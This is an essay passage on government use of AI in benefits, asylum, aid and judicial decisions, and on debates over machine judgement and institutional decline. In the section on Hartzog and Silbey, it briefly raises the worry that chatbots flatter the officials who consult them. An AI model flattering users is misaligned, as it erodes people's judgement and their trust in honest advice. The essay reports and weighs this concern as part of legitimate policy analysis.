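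There are other plausible causes. In NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, employees describe quotas, mandatory overtime and heavy pressure to close cases. The department has lost 2,400 claims processors since January 2025. It also refused 39% of claims in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, up from 35% in fiscal 2024, and people whose claims fail have more reason to ask for a review. Automation may worsen the effect of these pressures, since a rater with a quota has less time to check the evidence behind a summary.

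The tool contributes to some errors, so Slaven goes too far in saying there is "no evidence to suggest" that it is causing them. In a 2025 case, the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's service records, after the department had refused an asthma claim without an asthma examination. Staff at three regional offices told the American Legion that the tool often missed details. These reports don't show how many errors the tool contributes to, but the department could find out more by comparing error rates for the same condition before and after the tool reached each office. By January 2023 the project had expanded to eight offices and 56 more conditions, so there should be plenty of data to compare.

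The department also argues that its accuracy is improving. In its own sample of decisions, which includes both approvals and refusals, it scores about 94% of individual conditions as correct. The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, reported a figure of 84% for whole claims. The figure for whole claims is lower because a claim often covers several conditions. If a claim covers three conditions and each has an independent 94% chance of being decided correctly, the chance that all three are correct is 83%. Accuracy in the sample can rise while reviews expose more errors, because the reviews cover only decisions that veterans chose to challenge. But a senior official in the inspector general's office told NOTUS that her auditors find more errors than the department does, partly because the department checks its decisions against a limited list.

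The evidence that automation made the department faster has the same weakness as the evidence that it caused errors. Government Executive (2025) reports that the department's press secretary at the time attributed part of the improvement to automation. The backlog, claims waiting at least 125 days, fell from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to around 70,000. But the department had earlier hired 7,300 extra processors, and its total inventory had already fallen by nearly half between early 2024 and January 2025. The number of pending higher-level reviews has doubled since then. Many veterans are getting a first decision sooner, but some of the delay has moved to the review stage.

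### When software grants the claim

The department uses a different system for the survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected with their service. The system takes data from documents such as death certificates and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets the rules, the system can grant the benefit and send the letter without human involvement. If it cannot grant the claim, it passes the file to a person, so no survivor receives an automatic refusal.

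The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covered an estimated 8,100 automated grants over a year. The evidence supported most of them, but at least 2% led to improper payments, worth $2.7 million or more in total. Some of these payments occurred because the system had not checked that the claimant was eligible.

The paperwork was far worse, with a legal or procedural defect in at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and at least 7,000 notices left out findings in the survivor's favour, which bind officials who review the claim later. A widow with a sound claim may still be better off with quick payment and a poor letter, at least until someone reopens her case.

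An analyst had reported the missing evidence lists in April 2020, a month before the department began phasing in the system. The department closed the report that month without changing anything, so the rules kept producing the same omissions. Inspectors found similar defects in decisions from autumn 2025.

### Asylum summaries in Britain

Britain's Home Office has measured the time savings from AI more directly. In 2024 it tested a language model that summarised asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, and a search assistant that found and summarised official information about applicants' home countries. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared officials who had each tool with officials who did not. The summaries cut transcript review time by 23 minutes, or 32%, and the search assistant saved 37 minutes per case. Checks on a sample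 of decisions found similar quality with and without the tools.

The finding about quality is weaker for the summaries than it looks, because technical specialists checked every summary before officials used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The 23 minutes do not include the specialists' time. In ordinary use, the Home Office would have to keep paying for these checks or let officials work from a faulty summary in about one case in eleven. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so officials who doubted a sentence had to search for its source, and some said this left them with little time saved.

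The comparison was small, with 334 cases using summaries and 95 without, and officials logged their own times. None of the officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is weak reassurance because they could not report the effect of an omission they never learned about.

The trials are also old by the standards of this technology. Alsherif (2026) identifies the summariser's model as ChatGPT-4 in *Saving time, risking lives*, an article for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group. Newer models may well produce fewer faulty summaries, but Norris (2026) still relied on the pilot figures in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament. Alsherif reported that the search assistant was already in use and the summariser was due to follow in January 2026.

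If the two savings can be added together, they come to an hour of an official's work per case, which is valuable in an overstretched office. But asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average when the Home Office published its evaluation, according to EIN, an immigration-law information service. An applicant wrongly refused because of a bad summary would wait far longer for an appeal than any time the official saved on the first decision.

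### Reaching more people in Michigan and Togo

AI can also let an institution do work it previously lacked the staff to do. Michigan's health and human services department uses an AI tool to review food-assistance cases before paying benefits. In March 2026 an official told state senators that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months, more than a team of people could review in a year, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*. The official said it had found more than $150,000 in "potential payment errors" in about 1,500 of those reviews.

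That is about $100 per review, but it doesn't show how many of the flagged payments were wrong. Every false alarm takes up staff time and could delay money a family needs for food. The state has a strong incentive to flag payments, because a new federal law makes states with error rates above 6% pay part of the cost of benefits. Michigan's rate was nearly 10%. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked for evidence that the tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English. Michigan has reason to be careful, because an earlier automated system at another state agency, MiDAS, wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud.

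When the pandemic began in 2020, Togo's government wanted to send cash to poor people but had no full register of them, so it used AI to find people it could not otherwise identify. For a rural phase of the programme, Novissi, researchers surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards and trained a model to predict consumption from phone records. The government then sent money by phone to people the model predicted to be among the poorest.

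Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*, estimated that using phone data to target aid in Togo left out 4% to 21% fewer people who should have qualified than the geographic methods the government had considered. The phone method would have left out 9% to 35% more of these people than a complete social register. But Togo had no such register, and building one during a pandemic would have delayed urgently needed aid.

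*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), by much the same team, later reported a randomised trial of the payments. Surveys showed that the money improved recipients' food security and mental health, but estimates based on phone data did not show these effects. A model that can roughly rank people by poverty may therefore miss a change in someone's circumstances. That matters less for a one-off emergency payment than for a permanent benefit, where the state has to notice when a family falls into poverty.

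### Why some tasks can go faster safely

These cases differ largely in how soon someone would notice a mistake. The Home Office's search assistant points officials to a policy note, which they must open before relying on it, so they have a good chance of seeing straight away if it's the wrong one. But an official wouldn't notice an omission from a summary, like the surgeon's note missing from Ruth's, without rereading the whole transcript. References would make it easier to check what a summary includes, but wouldn't reveal what it leaves out.

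Judging that a file is complete is riskier still, because it stops the search for evidence. If the veterans' tool wrongly concludes that a claim needs no examination, the rater gets a file that looks complete but is missing evidence, and a quick first decision only produces the error sooner. The error may be discovered only months later, if the veteran asks for a review, and correcting it then takes a new claim.

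Institutions can limit this risk by letting software speed up only one outcome. The survivors' system can approve clear claims quickly and sends doubtful ones to a person. Some money still goes to the wrong people, and some surviving spouses miss an extra allowance for a caregiver, but the system never refuses a whole claim because a rule failed to recognise an unusual case. The Department of Veterans Affairs could do the same with evidence gathering by letting its tool order examinations automatically but requiring a person to confirm that no examination is needed. This would sacrifice some speed, and unnecessary examinations would add delays, so it would need a trial that counted the days from a veteran's first application to the final correct decision.

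## Is it wrong to be judged by a machine even when the machine is right?

Suppose software correctly rejects Ruth Dacey's disability claim. The agency told her beforehand that no examiner would look at her file. The system can be audited, independent testers have found that it makes fewer mistakes than examiners, and Ruth can appeal to a judge. No real system is known to meet all these conditions, but imagining one lets us set aside complaints about errors, secrecy and missing appeals. Any objection Ruth still has must be to machine judgement itself.

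Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare, bail and sentencing. He argues that there is no general reason to let people insist on a human. But he is asking about a legal right, which is harder to justify than a moral objection. Ruth might have a reasonable complaint about how the agency treated her without having a right to a different procedure.

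### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made one of the earliest objections. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and it disturbed him that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he took up a question from John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, about what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. McCarthy's answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum did not reply that computers would get cases wrong. He accepted that they might sometimes decide correctly, but thought they would do so on grounds that no human should accept. His argument runs roughly like this:

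1. Calculation finds a way to reach a goal that someone has already chosen, while judgement includes working out what matters in the first place.
2. People learn what matters by living a human life, with a body, a childhood and ties to other people, and a computer has no such life.
3. When a decision about a person calls for judgement, nobody should accept it from something that lacks this understanding, even if the answer is correct.
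4. People should therefore not give such decisions to computers, however capable the computers become.

The best reply is that people have usually already chosen an institution's goals. Congress defined disability and the agency wrote detailed rules, so software that applies them doesn't have to work out what matters. Huq similarly argues that the designers of a machine learning system choose what it predicts, which facts it uses and which past cases it learns from, so human reasons shape the decision long before the system assesses Ruth. Fixing the reasons in advance may even protect her from an official's whims.

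This works well for routine cases and less well for cases the rules don't settle. If Ruth can sit for an hour on some days and for ten minutes on others, whoever decides whether she can hold a steady job also partly decides what "steady" means. A designer who chose the system's inputs three years ago never thought about that question.

Even so, Weizenbaum's claim that a correct answer can be unacceptable because of how a machine reached it needs more support than he gives it. One possible reason is that an answer reached on bad grounds may be right only by luck, but that doesn't apply to a reliably accurate system. Another is that people deserve a judge who understands what the decision means for them. Two legal scholars have developed this second reason, which concerns the relationship between the judge and the person judged, into a theory of democratic equality.

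### A judge who could be in your place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, hold that a judge should be someone who could stand where the defendant stands. They use the criminal jury as their main example. A juror in a theft trial knows that she could have been the accused and might be one day. Their argument has these steps:

1. In a democracy, people govern one another as equals.
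2. Equals may judge one another only if their roles could be reversed, so that those who judge are also exposed to judgement.
3. Nobody can put a machine on trial, send it to prison or leave it without an income.
4. A machine should therefore not judge people, even if it would do so more accurately.

They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

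Ruth's examiner passes this test because anyone can become disabled. But a British citizen who decides asylum claims at the Home Office will never need asylum in Britain. If role reversal were necessary, asylum decisions would be illegitimate whoever made them. A defender could reply that the official might have been born elsewhere, but that vulnerability is imaginary, and the argument against machines depended on a real one.

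In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role reversal is valuable because it serves other ends, which AI judges might serve in another way. A democracy may therefore need role reversal only while humans are judging. Suppose its purpose is to stop powerful people from imposing harsh rules that they will never face. A machine has no privileges to protect, so it may be enough that the legislators who write the rules and the officials who approve the software have to live under those rules too. This reply fails only if judgement by a peer matters in itself, as a sign of equal standing. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson seem to believe it does, since they argue that role reversal matters even if machines produce better results on every measure.

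In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later added that role reversal makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody can automate it even in principle. One possible reason is that mercy means choosing not to impose the full punishment when it would be just to do so. A programmer can tell a system to shorten the sentence of any defendant who is dying, but the shorter sentence is then what the rule requires.

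Huq answers that nobody has a right to mercy, because it is discretionary, so it can't support a right to a human decision. He also points out that mercy has become scarce in criminal justice. Both points are fair, but a court that could never show mercy might still be a worse court, even if no defendant could demand it. Huq gives a better answer only in passing, which is that officials can sometimes show mercy after an algorithm has made its decision. A governor's power to pardon already works this way, since it is used after the court has finished.

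### Sympathy and precedent

One experiment has compared a language model with real judges on something close to mercy. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier asked about thirty US federal judges to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case from the papers. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether an earlier ruling supported the lower court's decision. The defendant's portrayal strongly affected the judges' decisions, while the precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent but not the defendant's personal characteristics.

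Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Unlike the judges, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had in the same experiment. They tried several ways of prompting it to behave more like a judge, but none worked.

Someone who believes that mercy needs a human could take this experiment as support, because the judges reacted to the person in front of them and the model didn't. But the same tendency harms any defendant whom judges dislike, and the judges did not mention it in their reasons, so nobody could have challenged it on appeal. This is quite different from a judge openly reducing a sentence because the defendant is dying. The experiment also counts against Weizenbaum's contrast between machines that decide on unacceptable grounds and humans who decide on acceptable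 ones.

The result comes from one case and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Developers could probably train a model to respond to sympathetic facts. This wouldn't satisfy Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, who think the judge must be someone who could need mercy. No behavioural test can settle whether they are right.

### Individual consideration

Another objection is that a predictive model treats people as members of a statistical class. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes an ideal of individualised justice, under which people deserve to be assessed case by case, as unique individuals. He distinguishes this from what computer scientists call "individual fairness", which means giving similar results to people who are similar in the ways that matter for the task. A hiring model that gives two applicants with identical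 CVs the same score is individually fair in this sense. But it still generalises across everyone who shares those features, so Binns concludes that it treats each applicant as part of a very narrow group.

The objection can be set out as follows:

1. An institution should decide a person's case on that person's own conduct and circumstances.
2. A predictive model decides it on how other people with the same recorded features turned out.
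3. The model therefore wrongs the person, even when its prediction is correct.

Criminal risk scores give the objection much of its force. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, lists factors that can raise someone's score, including parental neglect, financial stress and experience of domestic violence. She worries that courts may treat people as predestined to commit crimes. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, contrasts an algorithm's authority, which comes from knowledge of populations, with the law's tradition of carefully evaluating the individual.

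The strongest reply is that everyone generalises. An examiner knows what Ruth's scan means only because doctors have seen many other damaged spines. Huq, drawing on the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, adds that designers can give an algorithm all the relevant information reasonably available, including facts about the individual. If the complaint is that the system had too little information about Ruth, they can add more. This defeats the idea that judging people by statistics is wrong in itself, but it leaves a narrower objection about the kind of evidence used.

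Huq explains that objection with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both are right, but if the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed and the owner would still have believed it was blue. Philosophers call the friend's evidence sensitive to the truth.

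The difference matters when an institution punishes people. If nine in ten of the cars left overnight on a street have no permit, and the council fines every owner without looking at the windscreens, nine in ten of the fines will be right. But drivers pay whether or not they have a permit, so the fines give nobody a reason to buy one. Huq accepts that insensitive evidence weakens deterrence in this way, but says that deterrence is the state's interest and not the individual's. This seems to overlook the drivers' own complaints. A driver who bought a permit can object that she could have done nothing to avoid the fine. Even a driver without one could fairly object that the council fined him for other people's behaviour, and only happened to be right about him.

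As Huq says, the objection doesn't apply to most current government uses of machine learning, which predict future events rather than assign blame for past ones. Nor does it apply to a machine that uses evidence sensitive to the facts of each case, such as a camera that photographs each windscreen. But it does give Ruth a useful test. A refusal would be insensitive to her condition if it were based on how people of her age and occupation usually fail, but not if it were based on her own scans and recorded tolerance for sitting, even if software read them.

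Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that in a society with deep structural injustice, predictive systems on their own cannot identify which cases are alike well enough to be procedurally just. For example, two applicants might both have thin medical files, one because he was healthy and the other because he could never afford a doctor. An examiner who knew the area might guess the reason, but a system could be accurate on average and still treat the two men as the same case. Better data would help, so this harm looks contingent, but the data would have to describe how society had treated each man, which medical records rarely do.

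### Recognition

The remaining objection is that people need more from an institution than the right result. It should also recognise them as persons, which involves listening and responding to them. On this view only a person can do that, so an automated decision withholds recognition however good it is. *AI in Everyday Life* (2026) similarly argues that even technically fair or explainable systems can cause relational harm because they replace an exchange between people with a classification. The paper relies on policy documents, earlier research and invented composite stories, without interviews or surveys, so it can illustrate the harm but not show how common it is.

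Huq doubts that human judgement is as respectful as this suggests. Going before an official who ranks people quickly can be humiliating. A powerful stranger hears about a person's failings and may take a dislike to them, often in public. A machine's impersonality could protect someone's dignity, and Ruth might well prefer to describe her depression on a form. But Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that the flaws of human decision-makers don't by themselves justify replacing them with machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

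Huq also argues that the law places little value on taking part for its own sake. American defendants have a constitutional right to a lawyer, and most speak through one, so he thinks the law protects their choice of representative rather than their personal involvement. But a lawyer is a person who puts the defendant's case to other people, so someone who wants a human to hear her may be content to let a lawyer speak for her.

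Huq says that the demand for human review might be little more than an "aesthetic preference" about how people deal with the state. He qualifies this in a footnote, acknowledging that some philosophers believe the state's moral authority depends on people taking part in the legal processes that affect them. Huq doesn't find this view convincing, but he admits that he cannot fully answer it because he offers no complete theory of what makes a state legitimate. His article therefore does not refute this deepest version of the recognition argument, though nobody has proved it either.

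### Huq's alternative

Huq's more constructive argument begins with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Most readers conclude that everyone should have access to such a person.

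Huq thinks the story misleads, because the same procedure would also be open to people the machine had correctly refused, whom he calls "Elizabeth Taylors". An official can't easily tell the Elizabeths from the Catherines, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. Some Catherines would still lose and some Elizabeths would win. He thinks people should be able to go to court to demand a well-calibrated machine decision, roughly one from a system whose estimates match what happens. He also thinks that when the system fails, institutions should repair it for everyone instead of correcting one case at a time.

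This is a serious argument against assuming that human review always reduces errors. It is much weaker against the objection to having a machine decide at all, which a better machine doesn't address. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* agrees with Huq and expects the public's preference for human decisions to fade. If it does, fewer people will object, but that won't show whether the objection was justified.

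### Sentencing tables, exams and hurried officials

An objection to machines is suspect if it also condemns practices that most people accept. Fixed sentencing tables are a good test of such objections. The US federal guidelines combine the seriousness of an offence with the offender's criminal record to give a range of months in prison, which anyone can look up. The guidelines bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Huq reports that differences between judges grew sharply afterwards. In one study the differences doubled, so that a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive six more months.

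Weizenbaum's argument and the demand for individual consideration both count against a binding sentencing table, which leaves the judge to do little more than calculate. Many people do object to mandatory sentences for this reason. The objection is therefore to rigid rules, and using a computer adds little to it.

Social Security has its own table for claimants who can no longer do their old job. It combines age, education, work experience and physical capacity, and in many cases it determines the result. If Ruth finished school, has no skills that transfer to another job and can manage only sedentary work, she counts as disabled at 53 but not at 48. The Supreme Court upheld the table in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), partly because the agency still assessed each claimant's abilities individually. Using software to look up the right cell would do Ruth no new wrong. Any objection would be to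 using software to assess her abilities, such as how long she can sit.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that compact rules can approximate experts' decisions well in several high-stakes settings. It suggests we may want decision-makers to follow a rule in most cases and use discretion in types of case that we identify in advance, or where the data are wrong or unusual. This would reserve individual consideration for the cases that need it, if someone can recognise them.

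Standardised exams show that people don't always need human attention to feel fairly treated. A machine can mark a multiple-choice test without anyone considering the candidate, and few candidates object. Their marks depend on their own answers, and would probably have been lower if they had known less. But in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled school exams in England, the exam regulator used a statistical model that relied partly on each school's past results. A pupil could lose a grade because of how earlier pupils at her school had done. The government abandoned the model within days, after protests.

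Hurried officials can also fail to give people individual consideration. Nevada planned to have an AI tool recommend rulings in unemployment benefit appeals, which a human referee would review and then sign or revise. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) quotes the plan's aim of cutting the process "from three hours to five minutes". The referee could lose her own job one day, so the role-reversal objection doesn't apply to her. But a claimant whose case gets five minutes receives little individual consideration or recognition. People who object to machines on those grounds are only asking for a human signature unless they also object to this referee and to officials who spent five minutes on a file long before AI arrived.

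### What people say they find fair

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) tested whether ordinary people share these objections. Participants in three experiments judged the fairness of algorithmic decisions that came with different styles of explanation. They raised concerns about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity, much as the philosophers do. The style of explanation affected their judgments mainly when the same person could compare several styles.

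Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia studied courts more directly in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Participants read about legal proceedings and rated how fair they were. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether there was a hearing and whether people could understand the decision. Participants rated human judges as fairer, but giving the parties a hearing before the AI and making its decisions easier to interpret both narrowed the gap. The researchers think such measures could perhaps close it.

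They also found that the preference for humans came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the person had a chance to speak or whether the judge understood their point of view. This is the reverse of what the recognition argument would lead us to expect. It also means that the ratings were partly based on an expectation that an AI judge would make mistakes. To that extent, they don't show what people would think of an AI judge that makes none, which is the case we are considering here.

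Even a perfect survey couldn't settle whether being judged by a machine is wrong, because people can be mistaken about how an institution has treated them. Ruth might feel more respected by a charming official who never opened her file than by a cold one who read it carefully. The participants were also judging imaginary cases and had nothing at stake. Huq expects that what seems dehumanising now will seem ordinary to our children. He may be right, but people also get used to bad treatment, so their acceptance wouldn't show that the practice was right.

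Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links people's feeling that they had a fair hearing to their later obedience to the law, though Huq notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence. Institutions therefore have some practical reason to offer hearings that people value. But a hearing that makes people feel better but cannot change the result would be a kind of deception.

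### From a parking fine to a prison term

Not much of this applies to an ordinary parking fine. A camera photographs a car in a no-parking zone, and software checks the number plate and posts a notice. Whether the car was there is a question of fact, the photograph would be different if it hadn't been, and few drivers want recognition from the parking authority. Perhaps one driver in several thousand stopped because a passenger was having a heart attack. That driver needs someone who can accept an excuse the rules didn't foresee. Drivers like her can appeal to a human, while software decides the other cases.

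Objections to being judged by a machine depend on more than the size of the loss. American hospitals use a formula based largely on blood tests to help rank patients waiting for a liver. A patient can die because of a low ranking, yet many people think a formula is fairer than letting doctors choose whom they would rather save. The formula compares medical need, so a low ranking doesn't mean the patient has done anything wrong.

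Criminal sentencing imposes both a great loss and blame. When a court sends someone to prison, it condemns him on behalf of the community, and he can reasonably ask who is condemning him and whether they would accept the same treatment. The arguments from role reversal and mercy are both strongest here. A machine might calculate the right number of months, perhaps more consistently than judges, but it cannot take responsibility for the condemnation or decide to impose less punishment than it was entitled to.

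Ruth's claim lies somewhere in between. The agency isn't blaming her, so she has a weaker case than a defendant for insisting on a human. But her income depends on a judgement about pain that no blood test can settle, and she may know things about it that nobody thought to record. If the software could ask her about them and give her answers proper weight, her remaining objection would be that no person had listened. That is a reason to offer her a conversation with an examiner, but not a strong enough reason to make her, or everyone behind her in the queue, wait another seven months for a less accurate decision.

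## Does AI weaken the institutions that use it?

Even if software decides Ruth Dacey's claim correctly and she has no complaint about the process, using it could leave the office worse off. The examiner who would have weighed her evidence gets no practice at it, and the colleague he would have asked about her scan never hears of the case. After ten years, the office may have nobody left who can do the work or notice when the software does it badly. Testing the accuracy of each decision wouldn't reveal the problem, since every decision might be right.

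Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue that AI weakens the institutions that use it. In their abstract, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

### How ordinary use could do damage

They use "institution" to mean the norms and values that people share across a field such as medicine or law. They call hospitals and courts organisations, which put those norms into practice through job titles, budgets and procedures. The Social Security Administration, for example, is an organisation, while the shared belief that a claimant deserves a reason for a decision belongs to the institution of law. An organisation can buy software, keep every job title and process more cases than before while the norms it is supposed to put into practice weaken.

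On this account, norms survive because people keep practising them. Senior staff correct junior staff, and a hierarchy makes clear who answers for a decision. People also argue about whether a rule still fits and sometimes change it, which is how an institution adapts. One of Hartzog and Silbey's examples is the March of Dimes, an American charity that set out to cure polio and turned to birth defects and premature birth once the vaccine had succeeded. A program trained to pick the charity's best polio projects would have kept picking them even after the vaccine.

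They argue that AI damages expertise whether or not it works. If the software is good enough to stand in for an official, managers under budget pressure will replace the official. The remaining staff get less practice, and nobody passes on what they know to a successor. If the software makes mistakes, staff have to find and fix them, and the ones they miss cause problems elsewhere.

AI also removes occasions for people to reflect on a rule or dispute it. When an insurer's software filters medical bills, no clerk applies the rule for refusing cover, so no clerk gets the chance to judge it unjust. Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to pass on a computer warning of incoming American missiles. The warning turned out to be false. An institution that replaces officials with software loses people who might have refused, because software has nothing at stake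 and any objection it produces carries no weight.

Their last concern is that AI could isolate officials from their colleagues. Officials who ask a chatbot instead of a colleague get less practice at handling disagreement, and a chatbot that flatters them may make ordinary colleagues seem tiresome. They may then avoid the awkward conversations that help people develop a shared purpose.

On this view, AI damages institutions through normal use, even when no one acts in bad faith. The argument relies on the idea of an affordance, a property of an object that encourages some uses and discourages others, as a mug's handle encourages lifting. A system that produces a finished answer in seconds encourages people to accept the answer and move on, and an official who does so is using the system normally.

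Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson propose allowing AI in a bureaucracy only if humans stay clearly accountable, staff can verify that the system works, and it doesn't undermine the bureaucracy's purposes. Hartzog and Silbey answer that people under pressure to save time or money will weaken these conditions, and that resisting the pressure takes superhuman willpower. They may well be right, but this makes the harm contingent, since an office with enough staff and firm rules could avoid it. The harm is inherent only if it also occurs in an office that meets the conditions. Hartzog and Silbey believe it would, but the case for that depends on how well the evidence supports each mechanism.

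Their remedies are milder than their diagnosis. They want to ban some tools outright, such as facial recognition surveillance, and their closing warning is about AI deployed everywhere and carelessly. In the podcast *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed this tension and the case for tools built for one institution. If such tools would avoid the damage, the harm comes from general-purpose systems and the way institutions adopt them.

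### Weaker than what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects in a reply that the paper never specifies what AI makes institutions worse than. It seems to compare AI with institutions as they ought to be, and real courts, universities and newspapers fall well short of that. The reply's abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, quotes Perlman's point that imperfect AI help looks different when the alternative is no help than when it is a competent lawyer. Perlman disclosed that the AI model Claude had helped him draft the reply.

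The objection is only partly fair. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions were already fragile. They claim that adding AI makes institutions worse than they would be without it, not that removing it would repair them. To test that claim, researchers would follow similar offices for several years, some with the software and some without, and none of the evidence Hartzog and Silbey offer comes from such a comparison. The answer to Perlman's question also affects how much there is to lose. An office whose examiners stay for twenty years and argue over hard files has more expertise at risk than one with heavy turnover and five minutes for each file.

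Horwitz sees the two sides as disagreeing about how to treat risk. Perlman weighs harms against benefits, while one can read the original paper as saying that the danger is so grave and irreversible that precaution should come first. Horwitz also suspects that the decline began before AI, because people inside many institutions had already lost their commitment to roles and hierarchy. If he is right, an institution that banned AI could still keep declining, though perhaps more slowly.

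The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus admires Hartzog and Silbey's paper but would narrow it. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he asks for the word "Generative" in the paper's title, because the critique applies to current approaches and not to every AI that someone could build. He is right to limit the critique to current approaches, but adding "Generative" would be a mistake. The paper explicitly includes predictive and automated decision systems, and the best-known measurement of skill loss involves software that generates no text.

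### Do people lose skills?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI software that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) studied how doctors who have grown used to the software perform without it. At four Polish centres, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

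*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

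A fall of six points matters because it means missed growths in real patients. But examinations were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the software was introduced, and the patients or the season may have differed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have come to rely on the highlighting and looked less carefully without it. If so, a few weeks of practice might reverse the loss.

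The review searched for direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians and found only this study. But an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points to "a reassuring signal" in research by Okumura and colleagues on the same kind of software. Doctors might learn from the highlighting where growths tend to hide, and beginners may have more to learn from it and less skill to lose than specialists. Prospective trials that separate doctors by experience are better suited to telling these effects apart. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trial.

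The evidence is weaker for office work. Hartzog and Silbey rely on a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. But people who think less about a task they have delegated haven't necessarily lost the ability to do it.

A school experiment comes closer to measuring ability. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils and gave some of them the AI model GPT-4 to help with mathematics practice. Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, and held back the answers. They did even better in practice and about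 as well in the exam as pupils without AI. The model is now old, but the contrast between the two versions still suggests that the harm depended on a design choice that could be changed.

In a benefits office, new examiners may be most at risk because they haven't yet built their skills. They learn on easy claims, which are the first to be automated. Their first file might instead be one like Ruth's, with a bad back, depression and contradictory notes, and the senior examiners who should teach them may be out of practice after five years of approving summaries.

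The office could protect skills by having examiners decide, say, one claim in ten without the software. This would take time and could mean some worse decisions, but it would also give the office independent human judgements to compare with the software's output. An office that finds these drawbacks unacceptable will probably lose the skill, and may not notice until the software fails or the law changes.

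### Can AI produce new ideas?

Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI makes institutions rigid because it can only draw on the past. They say it can recombine what people have already written but rarely produces a truly original idea.

Mathematics is a hard test of originality, since the first proof of a result can't be a copy. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even if mathematicians reject many of the manuscripts, the general claim that AI rarely produces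 anything new no longer looks tenable.

It doesn't follow that AI can renew an institution. A mathematician can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, but no such check exists for a proposal that "steady work" should now include jobs done from bed. Someone with authority has to decide that the old meaning no longer fits, and persuade others. A model's output may well include the proposal, perhaps before an examiner would suggest it, but whether anyone takes it seriously depends on the institution.

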